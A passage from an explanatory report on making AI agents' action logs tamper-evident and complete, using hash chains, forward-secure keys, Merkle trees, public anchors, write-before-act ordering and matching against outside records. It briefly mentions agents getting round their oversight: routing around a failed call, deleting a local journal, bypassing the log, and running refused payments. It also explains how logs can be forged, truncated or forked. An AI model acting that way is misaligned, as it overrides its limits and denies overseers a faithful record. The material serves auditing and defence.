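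But the employee can also replace all three fingerprints with the values in the last column, and then every link fits. Anyone who can overwrite the log can do this, because SHA-256 is public and needs no secret. At 48 microseconds per event, the speed of Bindschaedler and colleagues' Python recorder, rewriting a day of 10,000 entries would take about half a second. A chain held only by its keeper therefore reveals accidents and clumsy changes, but not a competent forgery by the keeper. The forgery does change the last fingerprint from 5be2 to c610, so anyone who received 5be2 beforehand can see that the log has changed.

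Removing the newest entries is even easier. If the employee deletes entries 3 and 4, the other two still match their fingerprints, and nothing in the chain shows that it was ever longer. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. They consider it realistic because an intruder will want to delete the entries from just before the break-in. Entries can also be lost by accident. Shaw found chains that passed every check after a database crash had wiped out their latest entries.

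### Keys that the recorder erases

A secret key can stop an intruder from recomputing the chain. A message authentication code is a fingerprint that depends on a key as well as the data, so only someone with the key can produce it. But the recording machine needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key too.

Schneier and Kelsey address this by changing the key after every entry and destroying the old one. Bellare and Yee developed the same idea, known as forward security, in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001), whose first version also dates from 1998.

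Suppose the shop's recorder starts with a key A₁ and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. The recorder writes entry 1 and uses A₁ to compute an authentication code for the entry's chain fingerprint. It then computes the next key, A₂ = hash(A₁), and overwrites A₁. It repeats these steps for each entry, so after entry 4 it holds only A₅. An intruder who breaks in at that point can compute A₆ and all later keys, but cannot reverse the hash to recover A₂, A₃ or A₄. The intruder can therefore change the refund in entry 2 and recompute the fingerprints of entries 2, 3 and 4, but cannot compute the authentication codes for the new fingerprints. The trusted machine can derive every key from A₁, so it will find that the codes for those three entries don't match their fingerprints.

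This works only if the recorder really destroys its old keys. A backup or a snapshot of the machine's memory could preserve one.

Ma and Tsudik found two weaknesses in the scheme. One is truncation, where an intruder deletes entries from the end of the log, because the trusted machine has no record of how many entries to expect. Schneier and Kelsey's logs end with a closing entry that an intruder cannot forge afterwards, but an agent's log may stay open for months before it gets one. An intruder who cuts off entries 3 and 4 cannot write a new entry 3, because that would require A₃, which no longer exists, so the log has to stop at entry 2. In a busy shop someone should soon notice that the log has stopped, but if the agent runs once a week, it may take days for anyone to notice.

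The other weakness is that checking only the latest code can miss changes to earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that a correct code on the latest fingerprint in effect authenticates all earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik show that this fails once an intruder has the current key. The intruder can alter old entries, recompute the chain up to the present and put a valid code on the newest fingerprint. The old codes no longer match, but a checker finds this only by testing each one. To fix both weaknesses, Ma and Tsudik combine each new code into a single running code and erase the separate ones. To pass off a log cut off after entry 2 as complete, the intruder would need the running code from just after entry 2, which the recorder has already overwritten.

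Anyone who can check an authentication code can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. Digital signatures avoid this because the recorder signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) added signatures to forward-secure logs, so that someone could check a log without being able to forge entries.

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of agent logs on a four-level scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Even signing doesn't prevent a log's owner from changing it undetected. The shop holds its own signing key and could have kept a copy of A₁, so it could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. This can be detected only if someone else holds a fingerprint of the original log.

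### Fingerprints that others hold

Such a fingerprint is an anchor if the owner cannot make its holder change it. The shop could email the latest fingerprint to its accountant every evening, which would reveal nothing about the customers. Once the accountant has "entry 4, 5be2", the shop can't alter any of the first four entries without being detected, because no rewritten chain would end in 5be2. It can't drop entries 3 and 4 either, because the accountant knows that there were four.

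Owners of several logs can also use them to check one another. In Schneier and Kelsey's version, two recording machines exchange the current fingerprints of their logs, and each writes the other's fingerprint into its own log. A forger would then have to alter both logs to avoid detection.

An anchor covers only the entries that existed when the owner sent it. If the owner emails one anchor each evening, the shop can rewrite the morning's entries undetected until then.

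### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry against an anchor takes a lot of data if the log is a plain chain. If the accountant knows the last fingerprint of a 100-entry log and wants to confirm that the $900 refund is entry 2, they have to recompute the chain from entry 2 to entry 100. In a log of 80 million events, an average check of this kind would take 40 million fingerprints, or about 800 megabytes, according to Crosby and Wallach in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their 2009 design needed about three kilobytes.

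A Merkle tree combines fingerprints, or hashes, in pairs. For a shop's log with four entries, the software first hashes each entry separately to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get g, and c and d together to get h. Hashing g and h together gives the root, which depends on all four entries.

To prove that the refund is entry 2, the shop gives the accountant the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of two fingerprints, a and h. The accountant hashes the entry to get b, combines a with b to get g, combines g with h, and compares the result with the root. Doubling the size of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so 100 entries require at most 7 fingerprints and a million require 20. With SHA-256, those 20 fingerprints take 640 bytes.

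The accountant can also use a consistency proof to check that this month's log still contains last month's entries. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives a small example of such a proof. It specifies public logs of website certificates, the files that browsers use to check a site's identity. The logs let a site's owner find out if someone has obtained a false certificate for the site.

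Their example, applied to the shop, starts with an accountant who received one root when the log had three entries and another when it had seven. The old root combined g with c. The shop now supplies four fingerprints: c, d, g and l, where l covers entries 5 to 7. The accountant combines them as follows:

- g with c, which must give the old root;
- c with d, which gives h;
- g with h, which gives the fingerprint of the first four entries;
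- that fingerprint with l, which must give the new root.

Both roots were computed from g and c, so the first three entries are the same in both versions of the log. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 fingerprints.

Crosby and Wallach also attach a summary to each branch of the tree, such as the largest refund in it. An accountant who asks for all refunds above $500 receives the list with a proof that it is complete. The shop can leave out a branch only by showing that the largest refund in it was $500 or less. The software hashes the summaries along with the fingerprints, so nobody can lower them afterwards without changing the root. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than one shop's agent would produce.

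### Different histories for different people

The shop could still keep two logs and show its bank a refund of $900 but the tax office a refund of $90. Each log would have a valid chain, root and signatures. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest operator of a certificate log can likewise give different clients inconsistent views. In their specification, they therefore treat each log as a trusted third party and leave the remedy to other work.

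The bank and the tax office can discover the deception by comparing roots. If they hold different roots for the same number of entries, the shop must have kept two versions, and its signatures on both roots prove it. Crosby and Wallach's design depends on such comparisons. Everyone who adds an entry sends the signed root to auditors, and at least one honest auditor asks for consistency proofs between the roots it receives.

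Auditors don't have to check every root, as long as each root has some chance of being checked. If an auditor checks a random tenth of them, an operator who issues 30 false roots has about a 4% chance of escaping detection. The operator can also publish each root where everyone will see the same value, such as in a newspaper, so that nobody has to pass roots around.

### Construction and tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

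Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and public anchors. After a fixed number of entries, 100 in most of the tests, the software closes an "epoch" and builds a Merkle tree over it. From the tree's root Mₜ it computes an epoch root:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

H is SHA-256, and Rₜ₋₁ is the previous epoch root, so the epoch roots form a chain. If somebody deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch root will not match the remaining chain. The software sends each 32-byte epoch root to a public blockchain, with a pointer to the previous root. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so that no single participant can rewrite it. The contents of the entries stay with the log's owner.

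The recorder takes 48 microseconds per event, mostly for the hash chain, since encoding the entry without the chain took only 6. Merkle trees and anchors hardly affect the time for a typical event because the recorder processes them only once every hundred events. Preparing and signing an anchor raised the 99th percentile time to about 30 milliseconds, although a real system could send the anchor in the background. The chain and the Merkle trees use 36 of the 512 bytes per event, and the entry's structured fields use the rest.

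The cost of anchoring depends on how often the owner does it and which blockchain they use. The researchers compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a "layer 2", a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in batches. The table assumes one event per second.

| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Layer 2, per 100,000 events | Ethereum, per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
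| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The researchers measured the computation that 100 anchors used on a test network and converted it to dollars at assumed prices, so real costs will vary with fees. At these prices, a shop whose agent takes 10,000 actions a day would pay about 23 cents a day to anchor its log on the layer 2 every 100 events. The shop should also set a maximum time between anchors, because the last few entries on a quiet night might otherwise go unanchored until morning.

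To test detection, the team tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how many of the ten attempts each version of the system detected.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleting an entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reordering entries | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
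| Presenting a second history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry could reveal them. The Merkle tree caught those changes because the software had already included the last entry's fingerprint in the epoch's tree.

These results confirm that the software works as designed, but they are little evidence of how it would perform against a capable attacker. The chain could catch nine edits out of ten only because the simulated attacker didn't change the later fingerprints. An attacker who recomputed them, as the shop's employee did, would have defeated the chain every time, and the Merkle trees too if their roots were on the same machine. Only the anchored version would still have revealed the edits. The researchers note that detecting the removal of the newest entries after a break-in requires a copy of the log on another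 machine.

### When each kind of anchor is enough

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements. A signed digest is a fingerprint of the log that the log's owner signs and hands over. A transparency log is a public Merkle-tree log, like those used for website certificates. A timestamping authority receives a fingerprint and returns a signed statement of when it arrived.

| Arrangement | What a checker has to trust | What the parties must agree on first | Cost per event |
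|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The log's owner | Does not apply | None |
| Signed digest | The signing key | Whose key counts | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The operator of that log | Which log to use | Low |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Low |
| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running and its records stay final | Nothing | Medium |

For a company's internal audits, the researchers consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient. Two companies that already accept the same auditor may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping authority, which are simpler and cheaper. A public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. This comparison is based on reasoning, since the researchers built only the blockchain version and did not test the alternatives.

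The kitchen shop probably needs only locked storage in a separate account and a fingerprint of the log sent regularly to its accountant. A blockchain is easier to justify for the traveller with the unwanted business-class ticket, because the booking agency and the airline each keep their own log and the traveller chose neither. But companies that deal with each other regularly have a contract in which they can name a timestamping authority.

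A blockchain also leaves some practical problems unsolved. A checker has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, so the owner has to publish this somewhere. The checker also needs the entry and its proof, which the owner may have lost or may refuse to hand over. If the network is down, the agent keeps working, and its new entries have no anchor until the connection returns. An owner who wants time to edit entries can also delay the anchor, unless someone outside watches for late anchors.

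### After someone takes over the recorder

Fingerprints and keys cannot ensure that an entry is true when it is written. Whoever controls the recording machine decides what it writes, and Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes control. Kelsey repeated the warning years later in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), saying that such logs work only if the machine records events accurately in the first place. This is why the false entries that Dai and colleagues had a harness write passed the hash-chain check.

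Suppose the shop anchors its log every 15 minutes, and an intruder takes over the recorder at 10:12. Any change to the entries up to 10:00 would be detectable because it would conflict with the 10:00 anchor. The intruder can still alter the entries from 10:00 to 10:12 without detection until the next anchor at 10:15. Entries written between 10:12 and the time the shop regains control are worthless as evidence, even if they match the anchors at 10:15 and 10:30. Those anchors prove only that the entries existed in that form at those times.

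The anchoring interval therefore limits how much of the log from before the break-in is in doubt, here to at most 15 minutes. It does not shorten the period of doubt after the break-in, which depends on how soon somebody notices. If the recorder erases its keys, this can also protect the entries from the 12 minutes before the break-in, although the intruder could still delete those entries from the end of the log.

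Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They write that the problem would not arise with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, because the recorder could send each entry there immediately. Most agents run on machines with such a connection. Sending every entry to a separate, locked account within a second or so protects their logs better than an elaborate key scheme on the agent's own machine. Anchors then protect against tampering by the owner of that account.

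### Privacy and the erasure of personal data

A log of an agent's actions often contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. But deleting a customer's entry from a hash chain looks like tampering, and locked storage prevents the deletion.

The usual solution is to keep the contents out of the chain. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the chain and the Merkle trees cover only each event's number, time, tool name and a fingerprint of its full contents. In disclosure mode, the software encrypts each event's separately stored contents with a unique key.

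The software uses a one-way function to derive a key for each epoch from one master secret, and a key for each event from its epoch key. An auditor who receives the keys to three events can decrypt those entries, check that their contents match the fingerprints in the records, and follow the inclusion proofs up to the anchored root, but cannot work out any other key. This protection assumes that the auditor accepts keys for individual events, whereas a court that orders the owner to surrender an epoch key can read every entry in that epoch.

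Schneier and Kelsey's design also encrypts each entry with its own key, which the trusted machine can give to selected readers. The design derives this key from the authentication key using a one-way function, so a reader can decrypt the entry but cannot forge it.

Separate encryption also makes erasure possible. If the shop destroys the key to a customer's entry, nobody can read the contents, but the fingerprint remains and the chain still passes every check. In the Agent Flight Recorder, though, destroying the event's key is not enough, because the software can derive it again from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the owner must destroy or re-encrypt the epoch key. By the same logic, anyone who still has the master secret can derive the epoch key again. A shop that expects erasure requests would do better to generate a random key for each customer, store these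 keys outside the locked storage, and delete a customer's key on request. It would have to do this from the start, because it cannot later encrypt entries already locked in readable form.

The remaining fingerprint can still reveal the erased contents. If an entry contains only an order number and an amount, someone who knows the order number can hash it with each of the 100,000 amounts from $0.01 to $1,000.00 and see which hash matches. Schneier and Kelsey's chain avoids this by hashing the encrypted contents. Adding a random value to the contents before hashing also works, if the shop erases that value along with the contents.

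Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR is a legal question. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the answer depends on the jurisdiction, how long the owner keeps the data, and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person. The time of an event and the name of the tool stay readable in their records. If the shop's agent sent only one refund at 10:42 that day, the payment company's records would show who received it.

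## How to ensure that no action runs unrecorded

Hash chains and anchors protect entries already in the log, but they don't help if an entry disappears before anyone has copied its fingerprint. Shaw gives the example of an agent that asks to refund $450. The policy decision point, the service that returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval" for each tool call, allows the refund, and the agent issues it. The log's database then crashes and loses the last few seconds of entries. After the restart, every remaining entry still matches its fingerprint, so the log passes the check. The customer has the $450, but an auditor can't tell from the log who authorized the refund.

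The hash chain worked as designed, but it protects only integrity. Completeness depends on events outside the log, so no calculation on the log alone can establish it. Zhao and colleagues point out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that an international standard for financial auditors also treats completeness separately from whether the recorded events happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their Agent Flight Recorder, which guarantees the integrity of the events that reach it but not that every event reaches it.

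Sequence numbers, which Sardianos and colleagues use to expose missing entries, don't help in the $450 case, because the lost entry was the newest. After the restart, the database gives the lost entry's number to the next decision. An anchor would reveal the loss only if the owner had sent it in the short time between the refund and the crash.

### Writing the record before the action

Records often go missing because the software writes them too late. According to *Decision Records* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, most audit software produces a record only when the action happens. Shaw lists several systems that write even later or drop entries. Open Policy Agent, an engine for evaluating access rules, keeps its decision logs in memory, uploads them periodically, and discards the oldest when the allotted memory is full. NovaFabric, a recorder for agent runs, drops events when it can't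 reach its collector, because its designer holds that recording must never stall the agent. The operators of one company gateway for language models reported that their first audit queue had silently lost data in production. Such designs suit performance monitoring, where a few missing entries do little harm, but they are a poor basis for proving who authorised a payment.

To make the action depend on its record, the software has to work in this order:

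1. Decide. The policy decision point checks the refund against the rules and, if they require it, waits for a person's approval.
2. Write durably. The recorder adds an entry with the proposed call and the verdict, and waits until the storage confirms that the entry would survive a crash.
3. Release the action. Only now does the gateway send the refund to the payment company.
4. Record the outcome. A further entry, linked to the earlier one, holds the payment company's reply.

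Step 2 takes more than an ordinary write, because the operating system normally reports success as soon as the data is in memory and copies it to the disk later. A power cut in between erases the data. To prevent this, the program can request a flush, which forces the data onto the disk, and wait for it to finish. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, waits for the flush by default before it confirms a change. It also has a faster asynchronous setting that confirms first, but its manual warns against using that setting when someone will rely on the confirmation to act in the outside world. Paying a refund is such an act.

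Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that a service that answers before any storage operation has finished cannot guarantee that its evidence survives a crash, because it can crash immediately after answering. Adding queues or signatures does not change this. Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt for each decision, recording whether the entry was durable when the service answered.

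Steps 2 and 4 protect against different losses. If the gateway crashes after step 2, the log shows an allowed refund with no outcome, and the staff know to ask the payment company whether it went through. If the software wrote only the outcome, a crash just after the payment would leave no record of the refund.

The restarted software must then decide whether to send the refund again. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that resends it with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognise and ignore a repeat. This protects the shop only if the key reaches the receiver. Janus's proxy for Model Context Protocol tools does not yet pass the key on, so a tool that crashes halfway through a call may receive the same call twice.

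The agent must also be unable to act before the entry is recorded. Janus's proxy holds each call until its entry is durable. Developers can instead build Janus into the agent's program as a library, but then the program runs the action itself once it has permission, and Janus cannot stop it if it ignores a refusal. If the program made a refused payment, the log would contain the refusal, and only the payment company's records would show that the money went out. The kitchen shop is therefore better off if only its gateway holds the payment token.

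### When the log is unavailable

The log's database will eventually crash or its disk will fill up, so the shop has to decide in advance what happens to a refund that arrives during the outage. A fail-closed system refuses the refund, while a fail-open system lets it run. A well-designed fail-open system also writes a gap marker, a record that the call ran without a decision. In the system Shaw tested, the client library flushes the marker to a journal on its own disk before the call runs and delivers it to the main log afterwards.

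Vault, a program that companies use to store passwords and keys, does not respond to requests when none of its enabled audit logs can record them. HashiCorp's *Audit devices* explains that attackers could exploit logging failures if Vault ignored them. If Vault has several logs and one reports an error, a successful write to another is enough. But if a write to any of them hangs, all requests hang too. A second log on a remote machine can therefore prevent an outage, but it can also cause one. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* gives a network failure as an example cause.

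Shaw measured both settings by running a tool through the client library for 60 seconds at a time and shutting down one component for about 20 seconds of each run. The table shows totals over five runs for each component. The cache is a fast store for counters, such as the number of calls in the last minute.

| Component shut down | Fail-closed calls refused | Fail-open calls with a gap marker |
|---|---|---|
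| Log database | 199 of 2,183 | 62 of 1,888 |
| Policy decision point | 60 of 1,857 | 41 of 1,770 |
| Cache | 105 of 2,123 | 65 of 1,989 |

No fail-closed call ran without a recorded "allow", and every fail-open call that ran left a decision or a gap marker. The shares look small partly because the test program made fewer calls while it waited for answers. In a separate test, requests kept arriving at a fixed rate while the database was down, and 1,248 of 1,380 requests from the fail-closed role got no decision.

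During an outage, fail-closed logging stops most of the agent's work, while fail-open logging lets the agent work without rules or approvals. A gap marker shows the owner that a refund went unchecked, but only after the money is gone. Fail-open logging also lets anyone who can fill the log's disk switch off the checks. Because the journal is on the client's machine, an agent with a command line there might be able to delete it. Shaw did not test that, or what happens to the journal if the client crashes.

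The shop should make refunds and deletions fail closed, because a customer can wait a few minutes for $38 and nobody may be able to restore a deleted table. Looking up an order changes nothing, so it could reasonably fail open with a marker. The choice is harder for an agent that blocks stolen accounts, because refusing its calls during an outage also does harm. Shaw mentions a logging tool, Tracekit, that lets developers set the fail mode separately for each class of tool, which suits this mix of actions. The shop should check the setting, because the product in Shaw's tests fails open by default. It should also expect an overreaching agent to look for another route when a call fails, as the PocketOS agent did after its credential mismatch.

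### A test with 13 kinds of failure

The most thorough evidence that "write first, then answer" works comes from Shaw's study of Oathpost, a control layer for agents. Its policy decision point adds each decision to a hash chain in PostgreSQL before it answers, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw, who built the system, defined five properties of a complete record:

- Answer recorded: every decision that a client received has exactly one entry, with the same verdict.
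- Single record: no request has more than one decision entry.
- No phantom record: every decision entry belongs to a request that a client really sent.
- Chain intact: the numbers have no gaps and every fingerprint matches.
- Fail mode honoured: a fail-closed role runs a call only after a recorded "allow", and every call that a fail-open role runs leaves a decision entry or a gap marker.

The table above covers the last property. To test the other four, Shaw had a client send 30 requests a second for 75 seconds and keep its own list of what it sent and what came back. In most runs a fault began after 20 seconds and ended after 40. The 13 kinds of fault were killing, freezing, slowing or cutting off the database, filling its storage, and killing or freezing the other components. Shaw ran each kind, plus a fault-free condition, five times, for a total of 70 runs. After each run a checking program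 compared the client's list with the chain.

The clients sent 155,946 requests. They received decisions on 125,112, refusals on 29,166 and no answer to 1,668. The checking program found no returned decision missing from the chain, no request with two entries and no entry without a request. All 70 chains passed their integrity checks. The table shows the fault-free condition and six of the faults, each with 11,139 requests.

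| Fault | Decision returned | Refused | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Decision later than 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Database frozen | 8,536 | 2,567 | 36 | 31 | 161 |
| Database 100 ms slower per exchange | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
| Log storage full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision point killed three times | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
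| Cache killed | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |

The checking program might have found nothing because it couldn't detect missing entries, so Shaw repeated the database crash with PostgreSQL's asynchronous setting, which confirms an entry before flushing it to disk. Over five runs, the database lost 7 decisions that the client had already received, at least one in each run, and the checking program detected every loss. Every chain still passed verification, as in the $450 example. With the normal setting, five runs of the same crash lost nothing.

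The zeros are less conclusive than 125,112 decisions might suggest, because a decision is at risk only in the fraction of a second around a crash. The number of crashes therefore matters more, and most faults occurred just five times. Shaw stopped only the database program and never cut the power, which is a harder test of whether data has reached the disk. Everything ran on one laptop, with one fault at a time and nobody trying to tamper with the log. The deliberate failure showed that the checking program can detect a missing decision, but Shaw did not test whether it can detect duplicates or phantom entries.

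The study also shows that a recorded decision does not prove that the action ran. In 287 cases the client never got an answer even though the chain contained a decision. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time Oathpost's client library would have stopped waiting. In one case the database saved an "allow" just before it crashed, the confirmation never reached the decision point, and the client got an error, so a fail-closed client would not have run the call.

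An accountant who added up the "allow" entries for refunds would therefore overstate what the shop had paid. A fail-open client can also leave confusing records. When the cache was down, 65 calls had both a gap marker and a decision, because the client stopped waiting and ran the call while the decision point was still working on it. Shaw suggests that the client send its deadline with each request, so that the decision point can refuse late ones, and that each gap marker refer to the decision the client gave up on. Neither change was in the version Shaw tested.

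### What the guarantee costs in speed

At 20 requests a second, Oathpost's decision point took 28.6 milliseconds per decision, of which writing the entry took 12.9, or about 45%. One customer's chain handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second over five repetitions, which ranged from 19.4 to 63.9, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. This is ample for the kitchen shop, whose 10,000 actions a day average about one every nine seconds.

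The hash chain limits the write rate as much as the disk does. Each entry needs the fingerprint of the one before it, so Oathpost locks the chain while it writes an entry, and all other entries wait. One chain could sustain at most about 77 entries a second, from which Shaw calculates that each entry holds the lock for about 13 milliseconds. Waiting for the disk takes only about 2.5 milliseconds of that. Shaw estimates that four exchanges with the database take another 4.5, and attributes most of the rest to preparing the entry.

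Switching to the asynchronous setting therefore gained almost nothing. The sustained rate rose from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second, well within the variation between runs, and with this setting the log loses entries in a crash. Separate chains help much more, because they don't wait for each other. Four customers, each with its own chain, together completed about three times as many decisions as one customer. Distance between the decision point and its database slows decisions severely. Adding 100 milliseconds to each exchange between them cut the rate to about one decision a second.

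Beshane measured a far larger gap between safe and unsafe writing. On an Apple M4 Pro, a prototype that signed each entry but did not wait for the disk handled 27,193 requests a second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it flushed every entry to disk, it handled about 242 a second, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. Extra worker threads didn't help, because they all waited for the same lock. The rate stayed near 243 requests a second with one, four or eight threads, while the delay grew from about 4 to 32 milliseconds.

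The two studies disagree about the disk's share of logging time because they measured different systems. Beshane's prototype writes directly to a file and does little else, so the flush takes most of the time. Oathpost exchanges several messages with a separate database for every entry, and these exchanges take longer than its flush. A team that wants a faster log should therefore measure how long each step takes in its own system before it gives up durability.

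Batching entries raises the rate and keeps the guarantee. In a group commit, entries waiting at the same moment share one flush, and the service answers none of their requests until the flush is done. If 20 entries shared each of the 243 flushes a second that Beshane's computer managed, the disk would allow nearly 5,000 entries a second. Janus works this way, and Arslan reports 195,393 events a second with 256 programs writing at once. Arslan acknowledges that the test ran on a virtual machine whose disk may have confirmed flushes it had not carried out, so the figure may overstate what a real disk can do. To use group commit, Oathpost would have to release its lock before the flush, a change that Shaw proposes but has not measured.

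Beshane's prototype also groups entries into signed Merkle trees, which takes 97 milliseconds for 100,000 entries. Batching this way means later proofs take little computation, but it does not make an entry durable any sooner, so waiting only for the batch's signature before answering gives no extra protection against a crash.

Batching raises the number of entries per second but doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them. For an agent that takes one action at a time, only the wait matters, and it is short. Janus added a median of 5 to 13 milliseconds to a step under light load. In a trial with a real model that processed loan applications, all of Janus's work took a median of 81 to 126 milliseconds per application, while the model took more than 1.2 seconds. The overhead matters mainly to companies whose many agents share one log.

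A flush also protects only against failures that leave the disk intact. Arslan killed the main copy of a Janus log during a write and switched to a second copy. The second copy was missing one in 40 confirmed entries but still passed verification. For an entry to survive the loss of a machine, the recorder has to wait until another machine has also stored it, which adds a network exchange to every action.

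### Matching the log with an outside record

These measures protect the shop from its own software failures. An outsider, such as the shop's bank, can't tell whether the recorder wrote each entry before the action ran, or whether someone deliberately left entries out. Shaw's checking program could find missing decisions because the client had kept its own list. An auditor likewise needs a record that neither the agent nor its operators write.

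The payment company keeps its own record of refunds. Suppose its list for November contains 311 refunds made with the agent's token, and the shop's log contains 312 allowed refunds. The accountant matches them using an identifier that both records carry, and finds 310 pairs. Two log entries have no refund, perhaps because the decision arrived too late and the call never ran. One refund has no log entry, and that is the one to investigate. Comparing totals is not enough, because they differ by only one although three items don't match.

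Checking each refund in the log against the payment company's list tests whether it took place, and checking each refund on the list against the log tests whether any went unrecorded. Dai and colleagues found false and missing entries by making the same kind of two-way comparison with a second log kept outside the harness.

The outside record, or at least the part the auditor receives, must also be complete. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's action write a receipt for it and put the receipt in a public log. An inclusion proof shows that a given receipt is in the log, but not that a search returned every matching receipt. If a log operator returns only ten of twenty matching receipts, those ten still pass every cryptographic check. The paper's remedies include downloading the whole log and searching it locally, and sending each receipt to several independent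 logs so that one dishonest operator can't suppress it. Likewise, the accountant should ask the payment company for a full export rather than accept a list the shop has filtered.

### The case of the external emails

Zhao and colleagues apply this kind of matching to the promises that companies make about their agents. They argue that nobody can check a promise until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Article 12 of the AI Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim. (An amendment of July 2026 made the postponement of its recording duty law, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates.)

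Zhao and colleagues invented a teaching example about a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". They turn this into a claim that an auditor can test: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the email leaves. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.

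Three records bear on the claim. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and the mail gateway records every delivery. The verdict on the claim can take three forms:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one email in scope broke the policy.
- Supported: the records show that they captured every email in scope, and each one complied.
- Undecidable: anything else, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

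The auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true from the firm's settings alone. They show that the agent is allowed to email any address and that an approval step exists, but not what anyone sent in March. The auditor therefore examines individual emails.

| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant. The server shows that a person approved it at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15. | Complied |
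| tx-23 | The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but no grant. The gateway delivered the email to a press address. The server's log is complete for the period and has no matching grant. | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage move. | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway shows four deliveries from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has only three. The server has no matching grant, and people also use the account. | Undecidable |

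The verdict on the March claim is "contradicted" because of tx-23. Somebody may well have clicked "confirm" and meant it, but the agent's own interface wrote that confirmation, and the policy requires a grant on the server. The auditor found no grant for tx-31 either, but can't report a violation because the grant may have been in the part of the log that the firm lost. The fourth email shows how matching exposes a gap in a log whose signatures are all valid. The auditor can't tell whether the agent bypassed its log, the log dropped the entry or a colleague sent the email, but could have if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message.

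### Why one exception is enough and a signed log is not

Zhao and colleagues prove that refuting a claim that no action ran unrecorded takes much weaker evidence than supporting it. They assume that the firm may omit actions from its own log but never invents any, and that the mail gateway and the authorization server accurately record whatever passes through them.

To refute the claim, the auditor needs proof that the agent sent a particular email and a grant log that is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant for that email. Together, these prove a violation, whatever any missing records about other emails might contain.

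It is harder to show that a log supports the claim. Suppose the agent's log for a month contains two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The claim is true in the first case and false in the second, but the log is the same in both. A rule that answered "supported" would be wrong in the second case, so the only safe answer is "undecidable".

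Signatures don't reveal a missing entry. If three emails were sent and the firm submits signed entries for only two, both signatures are still valid. A hash chain over those two entries is also valid, and so is an anchor held by the firm's accountant, because the firm computes the anchor from the same two entries. Only something outside the firm's control can reveal the third email, such as a mail gateway that every email must pass through.

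When an AI company advertises "complete and tamper-proof logs", its customers can ask which record of the agent's actions is written by something other than the agent, and whether they or their auditor can obtain it. If no such record exists, customers may still find misconduct in the logs, but they can't use them to rule it out.

The proof depends on the outside writers being honest and separate from the firm's agent team. If the same administrator runs the agent and the mail gateway, the two logs are hardly independent. Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on real records. They propose a trial in which researchers plant known violations, delete records, or trim and re-sign a log, then count how often auditors reach the correct verdict, including "undecidable" where appropriate. Even a finding that a claim is supported would not show what the approver understood when approving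 an email.

### Actions on unrecorded routes

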